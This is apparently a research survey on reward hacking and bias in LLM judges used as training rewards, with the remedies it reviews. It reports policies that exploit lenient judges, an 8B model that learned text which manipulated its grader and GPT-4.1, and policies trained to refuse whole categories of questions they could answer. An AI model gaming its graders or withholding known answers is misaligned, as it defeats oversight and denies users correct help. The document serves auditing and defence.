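These experiments exaggerate the causes of hacking to make it easy to see, but researchers have also observed hacking without planting anything. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from a judge fine-tuned to check mathematics closely followed the reward from GPT-4o for about 450 training iterations, then diverged sharply. The original model, before fine-tuning, was a less accurate judge but caused no such split. Lyu and colleagues trained against the same two judges on hard problems and saw exploitation in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in one of three with the original. The fine-tuned judge graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the planted patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

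Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give open-ended answers to medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judging the answers against rubrics. A panel of three frontier models graded the answers on the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

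Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points in medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

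The early gains under the weak judge were partly real. On medical questions, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316. Training with a weak judge can therefore improve a policy at first, but the judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop.

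The weak judge erred by giving full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or just touched on the right topic. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. Policies write many half-complete answers even when none are planted, so training probably encounters these errors often from the first step.

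### Longer answers from an accurate judge

Even with the stronger judge, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters over the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of the weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and under 9% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. A longer answer has more chances to contain what the rubric lists, so even a judge with no preference for length would reward it under such a rubric, and no controlled-pair test of the judge would reveal the problem.

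The panel models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The size of that reversal depends partly on the wording of the prompt. The version without the rubric listed conciseness among its dimensions and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The October 2026 repeat of the CALM tests found that recent judges also tend to mark down padded answers. No people compared the answers in this study. The loss of factual correctness is harder to attribute to the judges' preferences, because the researchers also extracted the claims from the answers and found that the number of incorrect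 ones rose during training.

Answers grew more in training when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, reaching 4.1 times their original length on medical questions, compared with 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini's leniency may explain the difference, since it gives credit for a passing mention and a longer answer can mention more.

### When the stronger grader has the same weakness

Mahmoud and colleagues detected hacking by regrading with stronger models, which works only if those models do not share the original judge's flaw. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where a stronger model did share the flaw. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges as rewards. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

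Policies trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning first showed the usual pattern of rising scores from the training judge and falling scores from the standard one. Policies trained with the reasoning judges received high scores from both. The researchers read the answers and found that one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to produce text that manipulated the grader instead of doing the task. The same text also manipulated GPT-4.1, the default grader for Arena-Hard, which had played no part in the training. The policy ranked above several frontier models on that benchmark's creative-writing questions.

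The two kinds of judge agreed with the standard almost equally well before training, so the usual accuracy test was little help in predicting how differently they would behave as rewards. Agreement between the training judge and a stronger one is reassuring only if someone also reads a sample of the answers.

### Verbal tics in a released model

Developers rarely report the unintended stylistic habits their models pick up in training. Wang and colleagues cite several reports of length bias, self-praise and flattering tone from researchers who train with rubrics. The most detailed account of a released product is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors.

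Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that the mentions came mostly from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The prompt for the personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the excess. OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage the personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

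All three conditions for growth seem to have held. The model occasionally produced the metaphor, the reward favoured it, and this preference appeared between answers to the same task. The case also resembles the CHERRL features that surfaced early. Mentioning a goblin is one way of being playful, so the word would often have appeared in answers that deserved a high score for playfulness. OpenAI's comparison therefore does not prove that the reward favoured the word itself, since the outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Only pairs of answers that differed in the metaphor alone could settle this. OpenAI also did not publish the size of the score difference.

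The tic could also grow through fine-tuning data. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Training on such examples raises the tic's starting frequency in the next model, much as Lyu and colleagues did on purpose. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Mentions also rose in responses without the Nerdy prompt, a kind of carry-over discussed in the next section.

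### From planted patterns to ordinary style

The prediction is different for headings, length and a warm tone than for the planted patterns of Lyu and colleagues. These style habits are common from the start, so the policy doesn't have to discover them. They raise the score slightly and can appear in a good answer, whereas a planted pattern replaces a good answer and turns a fail into a pass. Several style habits could therefore grow together, and quality could decline gradually or not at all.

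Neither planting experiment tested preferences this mild. The smallest bonus in CHERRL was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy on problems with whole-number answers. The reasoning behind exposure can still give a rough estimate. If training could adjust the share of each kind of answer directly, a feature's share p would at first change in proportion to

p(1 − p) × d/s,

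where d is the amount by which the feature raises the grade and s is the standard deviation of the grades within a group.

Suppose 40% of a policy's answers have headings, which raise the grade by 0.02, and 0.1% contain self-praise, which raises it by 0.5. If s is 0.2, the pull towards headings is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, and the pull towards self-praise is 0.001 × 0.999 × 2.5, or about 0.0025. At first, the mild preference for a common feature changes the policy's answers almost ten times as much as the strong preference for a rare one. But self-praise grows much faster relative to its starting share, so it could dominate later in a long run, as it did in CHERRL after more than 450 steps.

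A real policy doesn't adjust one kind of answer at a time, so these numbers are useful for ranking risks but not for predicting when they will appear. An auditor can estimate d from controlled pairs, and p and s from samples of the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples per policy and question set, about 5% of the answers in one of their runs. The auditor should also check whether the feature tends to accompany good answers, because if it does, the clean reward will push in the same direction as the bias. These quantities change as the policy does, so the auditor needs to repeat the estimate during the run.

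## What the trained model carries over to new questions

A developer trains a model on thousands of questions and then releases it to answer whatever users ask, so a judge's bias matters most when it affects answers to questions the judge never graded. For example, OpenAI designed a playfulness reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, but ChatGPT also began to mention goblins more often without that personality.

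In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which of a judge's effects on a trained model carry over to new questions. Across 814 training runs, the judge's verdicts on single answers had almost no effect on new questions, but its doubts about a whole kind of question became a rule that the model applied to questions it had never seen.

### Learning when to say "I don't know"

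The policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Most runs used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public collections, so the policy saw each question about five times. The researchers then tested the policy on roughly 750 other questions.

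The graders included an answer key, five open judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each open judge saw the question and the answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted 18% to 55% of wrong answers, and most of the policies learned to answer nearly every question. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers, or as many as the answer key did.

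A strict threshold forces even a perfect judge to reject right answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A, it must reject at least

1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. On PopQA, where the training questions concerned well-known people, places and works, 83% of the untrained Llama policy's answers were right. A judge that accepts 35% of the answers must then reject at least 58% of the right ones. Its leanings affect only which ones it rejects.

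### Verdicts on single answers

On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the policy had memorised the mistakes that earned reward. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers with no pattern. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of its policy's wrong answers on training questions and 35% to 36% on new ones, which is the chance rate.

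Correct verdicts carried over almost as little. The researchers compared the trained policies with a simple rule: sample 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy, and abstain on the questions where the answers agree least, as often as the trained policy abstains. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers followed each question separately, the better graders' knowledge accounted for about one corrected answer in a hundred. A reward can only favour some of the answers the policy already gives, and the policy has no grader to rely on when it meets a new question.

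This result depends on the training recipe, which penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of answers to new questions changed, and two Llama policies trained with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy.

### The capitals of former states

To test whether the model had learned to doubt a kind of question, Yue and Vance asked it for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, the Llama policy knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 of the others. After training on PopQA with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, at the 35% threshold, it refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and 1% of the present-day ones. It said "I don't know" when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, but still named the capital of Kazakhstan.

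Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about former states. The policy answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected them because the threshold for acceptance was 0.98, not because it didn't know the answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic.

Training had changed whether the policy answered but left its ability to name the capitals mostly intact. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, the policy gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had previously refused to answer.

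Strictness by itself explains part of the loss. Policies trained with the answer key plus random rejections, which abstained as often as the judge-trained policies, refused 50% of the former-state capitals (Llama) and 19% (Qwen). The judges' own effect is clearer at the milder threshold, where they accepted as many answers as the key. There the Llama policy lost 42% of these capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, compared with 4% to 5% with random rejections. This result was unstable, with losses ranging from 10% to 68% across single runs with these two judges. Two other judges led to losses of only 3% and 7%.

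Runs without a judge provide the strongest evidence that the twelve answers caused the loss. For these runs, the researchers copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list, set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand, and changed nothing else.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | Llama, strict grader: capitals refused (%) | Qwen, strict grader: capitals refused (%) | Llama, milder grader: capitals refused (%) |
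|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 of 12 | 85 | 41 | not tested |
| 8 of 12 | 91 | 81 | not tested |
| 12 of 12 | 97 | 76 | 90 |

Each figure averages only two or three runs, but every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than every run with none rejected.

Verdicts on similar questions also matter. When a grader rejected the same number of training answers but scattered the rejections, the Llama policy gave up 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones. It learned to separate the two kinds only when the grader rejected one kind and accepted the other.

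The policies also refused questions about places other than former states. In an earlier test on mostly little-known present-day places, policies trained with the strict Qwen judge refused to give 61% (Qwen) and 80% (Llama) of the capitals they knew, compared with 17% and 63% after random rejections. The judges seem to have doubted the capital of anything except a familiar country. This resembles familiarity bias, though the study did not measure how predictable each answer was to the judges.

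### How a doubt becomes a rule

The Llama policy went further than its judges on former states. The strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, the policy refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The Qwen policy usually refused fewer questions about former-state capitals than its judge would have rejected, but when trained with a strict judge, it still refused 31% to 58% of the ones whose answers that judge would have accepted.

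The reward partly explains why a policy would answer or refuse a whole kind of question when its judge accepts only some of the right answers. Suppose the policy can recognise the kind of question but can't tell which answers the judge will accept. Answering every question of that kind earns an average reward equal to the judge's acceptance rate, and refusing them all earns 0.5. The OLMo judge accepts 16% of the right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day ones, so the policy does best to refuse the first kind and answer the second. This explanation is only approximate, because the Llama policy refused 85% of the capitals even though its grader rejected four of the twelve answers, a rate at which answering would have earned more reward. The grader in those runs also rejected many right answers to other questions, which probably made the policy more cautious overall.

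### Why the usual checks miss it

A developer who monitored only accuracy and the abstention rate would not have noticed the missing category. At the 35% threshold, policies trained with judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but had little effect on how many. In the hand-set runs with the milder grader, policies that lost 90% of the category abstained on 6% of new PopQA questions, compared with 8% for policies that kept it.

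A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but at the 35% acceptance rate it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, because the judges tended to reject the same ones. The policies trained with the panel refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. At a looser setting the panel would have rejected only two or four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance did not train with that setting.

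An auditor can check before training whether the judge tends to reject correct answers to some kinds of question. The auditor takes the answers that the policy gives in at least 31 of 32 samples and counts how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. This needs no labels because most of these answers are right. The strict judges rejected 75% of these answers on questions about former states, compared with 46% and 39% across all questions for the two policies.

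A similar count, using answers known to be right, identified questions of the form "In what country is X?" as another category at risk. On new questions of this form, the Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of those they had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% after training with random rejections. At the milder threshold, the count no longer predicted which kinds of question the policy would refuse. The count also works only if the auditor sorts the questions finely enough. Questions about capitals, for example, had a low rejection rate overall because most of those in the training set concerned familiar countries.

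### A reward without a judge

A developer might do without the judge if it adds little knowledge and raises several doubts. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

Policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The Qwen policy refused to name 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 11%. The method failed for the Qwen policy on the TriviaQA collection, where it scored 3.4 points below the policy trained with the key. The Qwen policy was overconfident there. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 samples to agree seemed to solve the problem, but finding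 the right number requires a set of labelled questions.

Better graders still helped somewhat. Training with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher than training with the majority answer, and training with a judge that saw the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher. Neither run lost any of the capitals at its normal threshold. The majority method also works only when software can tell whether two answers match. On a question such as whether voting should be compulsory, it would reward whichever position the model already takes most often.

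### Why style travels easily

Yue and Vance compared the grader errors on a common scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers with no pattern | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges would reject | 0.09 |
| Rejected right answers according to a strict judge's own doubts | 0.17 to 0.27 |
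| Accepted most wrong answers of five words or more | 0.67 |
| Rejected most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

In all 8 runs with the grader that rewarded long answers, the trained model also wrote long answers to new questions. A model can reuse a memorised answer only if it gets the same question again, and it can apply a learned refusal only if it recognises the kind of question. But it can lengthen an answer, add headings or mention a goblin whatever the question is about.

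The policy also has more chances to learn a style preference during training. The twelve former-state questions, each seen about five times, gave it roughly 60 groups of answers to learn from. A preference for length can affect all 3,840 groups in the run if the answers in each group differ in length.

The effect can be useful. After training with the OLMo judge, the Llama policy answered one collection of questions in full sentences, about twice as long as its earlier answers. It was now marked correct on roughly a third of the questions that it had previously got wrong and still answered, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance read fourteen of the answers newly marked correct and found that most were real corrections, though the checking model had been lenient in accepting a few.

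Policies also pick up style when they write arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a policy argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels and judge its own arguments in pairs. The judge rated argument quality much as people did, and the policy adopted the kind of language the judge rewarded. On outside benchmarks, the policy became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but flattery and rewording of the question still affected its judgments.

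### Would a viewpoint tilt travel too?

A judge that gives slightly lower grades to one family of positions, such as those that favour government regulation, resembles a judge that doubts one kind of question, because in both cases the policy can recognise the disfavoured kind from the text. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with different base models reward different values. But Yue and Vance trained policies only on questions with definite answers. Their judges' rejections on open-ended requests did not concentrate on any category, so they trained no policy on those requests.

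Whether a tilt has any effect depends first on the training questions. The judge in the earlier example has a tilt of 0.5 standard deviations towards compulsory voting. If the user assigns the side, every essay in a GRPO group argues for the same side, so the tilt cancels out. If the policy chooses its side and the group splits evenly, essays for compulsory voting have an average advantage about 0.5 higher than essays against it. The policy would then get the most reward by always arguing for compulsory voting, even though the tilt is small. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit how far the policy shifts towards that side.

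The closest test of what happens next is by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They built a reward from 89 separately scored criteria, two of which measured how fully an answer developed liberal and conservative arguments. They then changed the weights on those two:

new reward = old reward + (β/2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score),

where σ is the standard deviation of the old reward and β sets the strength and direction of the tilt. For each of 1,000 questions on 18 families of political topics, the reward selected the best answer from a fixed pool, and the researchers fine-tuned three models on the selected answers. Raising β moved all three towards conservative positions. It did so on the training topics and also on seven families kept out of training, including abortion, guns and climate.

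This shows that a political preference in a reward can spread to other topics, but under favourable conditions. The researchers set the tilt deliberately, and even at the smallest non-zero β, which was 1, a one-point difference between the two scores moved the reward by half a standard deviation. They also built the pools to contain varied answers, so the models did not have to produce the favoured kind themselves. The researchers did not train the models by reinforcement learning.

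In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, then trained ordinary reward models on them. Models fine-tuned on the answers those reward models selected gave more stereotyped recommendations for jobs and also for films, which had not appeared in the biased data. The reward built from separate criteria passed on much less of the bias, because none of its criteria recorded which gender an answer favoured.

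Once a model learns to write slanted text on one subject, the slant can spread to other subjects without a grader rewarding it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers that leaned right or left. The answers were factually defensible, yet the models shifted in the same direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. The direction is not always predictable. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, expected a model trained to prefer coastal teams to become more liberal and one trained on Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political answers moved away from the original model's, but usually to similar positions.

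Other experiments show that a judge's scores can pass on a preference even when the graded texts never mention its subject. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges passed traits to neutral models through labels that recorded only which of two texts the judge preferred. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train a policy on a judge's scores for lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was told to love a particular animal, such as elephants, and the policy's own preference moved towards that animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several versions the policy's sampled answers hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. This route therefore seems a smaller concern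 for political opinions than a judge that grades the arguments themselves.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a judge with a measured viewpoint tilt and then tested the policy on other topics. It is therefore a hypothesis that a policy trained with a judge that scores one family of positions slightly lower will take those positions less often on new topics, possibly by a wider margin than the judge's tilt would suggest. A tilt that changes direction between topics, as in the reward models that favoured the left on climate and the right on taxation, might spread only to neighbouring topics.

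A direct test could combine the designs above.

1. The researchers divide political topics into a training set and a held-out set, as Gaebler and colleagues did, and write questions that let the policy choose its position.
2. They take a judge with little measured tilt and add a bonus of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 standard deviations to its grades for one side.
3. They train policies in pairs from the same starting weights, with the bonus on opposite sides. Comparing the two members of a pair removes the general drift that Terry observed.
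4. In control runs, they give the same bonus to a fixed, patternless half of the answers, whichever side they take.
5. On the held-out topics, they count how often each policy takes each side, then ask it to argue both sides. Readers from both sides rate the essays without knowing which policy wrote them.

Asking the policy to argue both sides has the same purpose as blocking "I don't know" in the capitals experiment. If the policy rarely chooses a position but argues it well on request, training has changed which side it chooses but not how well it can argue. The test would need many pairs of runs, because the loss of capitals at the milder threshold varied widely between runs that differed only by chance.

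## Correcting the judge with instructions, training and panels

Once auditors have measured a judge's biases, the developer has to decide how to correct them, and the more expensive methods do not always remove more of the bias. Rewriting the prompt costs almost nothing, while making a second call for each grade doubles the cost of grading. Retraining requires thousands of labelled pairs, and using a panel of judges multiplies the cost of every grade.

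### Prompts and procedures compared

The broadest comparison of cheap remedies is *Judging the Judges*, which Sadman Kabir Soumik published in April 2026. He tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025 on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human votes, on 200 pairs from LLMBar, the set designed to mislead judges, and on 375 controlled pairs:

- **Order:** 50 pairs of identical answers.
- **Formatting:** 50 pairs with the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and in plain prose, each shown in both orders.
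- **Length:** 50 pairs of a short answer and a padded version, and 25 pairs of a complete answer and a truncated copy.
- **Authorship:** 150 pairs of answers by different models.

The bias score is the share of verdicts that favor the answer with the feature minus the share that favor the other answer. It is 0 for a judge with no preference and 1 for a judge that always picks the answer with the feature.

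Soumik compared a minimal prompt with several remedies. In an order swap, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. With a rubric, the judge scores five criteria before giving its verdict, and with reasoning first, it writes a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined remedy asks for the rubric scores and the analysis in one prompt and runs it in both orders.

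| Judge | Preference for markdown, minimal prompt | Preference for padding, minimal prompt | Padding, reasoning first | Padding, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

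All five judges preferred markdown, but they differed on padding. When the longer answer was more complete, they chose it in at least 88% of cases, so Claude's slight preference for the unpadded version was not a dislike of length itself.

The preference for markdown may be partly justified, because it was strongest on mathematics and factual questions, where structure can help a reader, and weakest on creative writing. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is still far above it.

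Position bias was at most 0.04, but this was measured on identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. On MT-Bench, where the answers differ, swapping their order raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, so order still decided a fair number of its verdicts.

The next table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label and by how many percentage points each remedy changed that rate. Each cell gives the figure for MT-Bench first, then the one for LLMBar.

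| Judge | Minimal prompt (%) | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.3 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
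| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |

Claude and Flash improved with the combined remedy on MT-Bench, and their gains remain significant in both of the study's statistical tests after correction for 20 comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant in one of the two tests. The other MT-Bench changes could be due to chance.

Much of the contrast between the two benchmarks comes from how they treat ties. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while four of the five judges did so in 3% or 4%, so a procedure that produces more ties agrees with people more often there. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so every correct verdict that becomes a tie counts as an error. A tie does less harm in training than the LLMBar errors suggest, because it gives both answers the same reward instead of favouring the worse one.

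Higher agreement with voters did not reliably mean less bias. Having the judge reason first reduced the preference for markdown the most, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it raised GPT-4o's preference for padding by 0.30. The combined remedy raised Claude's agreement with voters more than any other remedy did, yet Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, to 0.73, and it went from preferring the shorter answer to preferring the padded one. With 50 padded pairs, a single score can be off by more than 0.2, but no judge's preference for padding fell when it reasoned first. A developer who chooses a remedy only because it improves agreement with voters could therefore end up with a reward that is easier to exploit.

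### Removing the cue, or telling the judge to ignore it

Soumik recommends standardizing the formatting before the judge sees the answers. Software can easily convert markdown to plain text, which prevents headings from affecting the grade. But the judge then can't see a table or numbered procedure that helps the reader, so the developer needs a separate check for tasks where layout matters.

Instructing a judge to ignore a feature is less dependable. In the October 2026 repeat of the CALM tests, every prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but the judges still gave padded answers lower scores. Elle likewise found no evidence that steering prompts overcame reward models' opinion biases.

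*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests two more elaborate instructions on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. One warns the judge about a particular bias. The other has the judge analyse its first verdict for possible bias and then decide again, which requires a second pass but no labels. A judge warned about length may start to penalise long answers, so the auditor should repeat the controlled-pair test with the feature on the better answer as well as on the worse one.

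Separate criteria did little on their own in Soumik's comparison, perhaps because the judge's verdict did not have to follow from its five scores. A reward that adds up the scores, like the one Gunjal and colleagues used, has to follow from them. But two of Soumik's five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, on which a longer answer can easily score higher, so adding up the scores could also reward length.

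A reference answer works best when there is one correct result, as in GPT-4's mathematics test. On an open-ended question, it can lead the judge to mark down a good answer that uses a different approach.

### Example verdicts in the prompt

Developers often show the judge a few graded examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* that the balance of accepted and rejected examples can change how lenient the judge is. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared short answers about videos with reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. They had it grade the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, changing only the four examples in the prompt, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The table shows the pass-rate drift and the share of bad answers accepted, which is calculated from the published error counts.

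| Accepted examples in the prompt | Drift, NExT-QA (points) | Drift, MSVD-QA (points) | Bad answers accepted, NExT-QA (%) | Bad answers accepted, MSVD-QA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 38 | 42 |
| 2 of 4, first set | −1.0 | −2.0 | 46 | 48 |
| 2 of 4, second set | −1.5 | +2.5 | 38 | 44 |
| 3 of 4 | +29.5 | +19.5 | 76 | 71 |

Giving the judge three examples of accepted answers made it much more lenient, but three examples of rejected answers did not make it stricter. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted flawed answers at least 30 percentage points more often with the accepted examples than with any other set. This leniency is dangerous when the judge is used as a reward signal, because the risk depends on how often it accepts flawed answers.

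Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept, so accepted examples strengthen that tendency and rejected ones only cancel it. Their figures give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge's acceptance rate was slightly below the human rate in three of four cases. They did not record the judge's probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have tested the idea directly.

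The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one small judge and one skewed set in each direction. The lenient set had a different mix of question types, but accuracy varied by only about 9 points between types, too little to explain a 30-point jump. A more extreme skew towards rejection might still make a judge strict.

Balancing the examples takes no extra work, and it is important because developers tend to choose good answers as illustrations. It corrects the judge's overall pass rate without correcting its individual verdicts. With the first balanced set, the judge's pass rate on NExT-QA was within one point of the human rate, yet 82 of its 200 verdicts were wrong, because 40 false acceptances nearly cancelled 42 false rejections. A developer who monitored only pass-rate drift would have thought this judge accurate.

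### Training on pairs that separate style from quality

Prompts and procedures don't change the judge's weights. To change its preferences more deeply, developers train it on pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive feature. In *OffsetBias* (2024), Park and colleagues produced answers that looked appealing but contained serious errors, and added them to the training data as losing answers.

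*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* develops this idea by writing the losing answers for one named bias at a time.

1. GPT-4o writes an extra losing answer that contains a subtle error and emphasises one feature, such as a confident tone. For biases that come from the prompt, such as order, the researchers alter the prompt instead.
2. GPT-4o then checks that the original winner is still better. This step removed 11.9% of the items.
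3. A judge first learns from about 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning per bias. GRPO then gives it a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and subtracts 0.5 for a malformed one.
4. A reward model instead learns to score the winner above all the losing answers at once, by minimising

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))].

Here s⁺ is the winner's score, the sum covers the scores s⁻ of the losing answers, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Two people checked 100 of the training items and found the intended feature in 87% of them and the right winner in 96%.

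The table compares this method with ordinary training and with training on OffsetBias data. The altered pairs come from the researchers' own benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. The last column shows the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Grader | Training | Correct on original pairs (%) | Correct on altered pairs (%) | Correct verdicts lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
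| | OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 |
| | One bias at a time | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| | OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 |
| | One bias at a time | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| | OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| | One bias at a time | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

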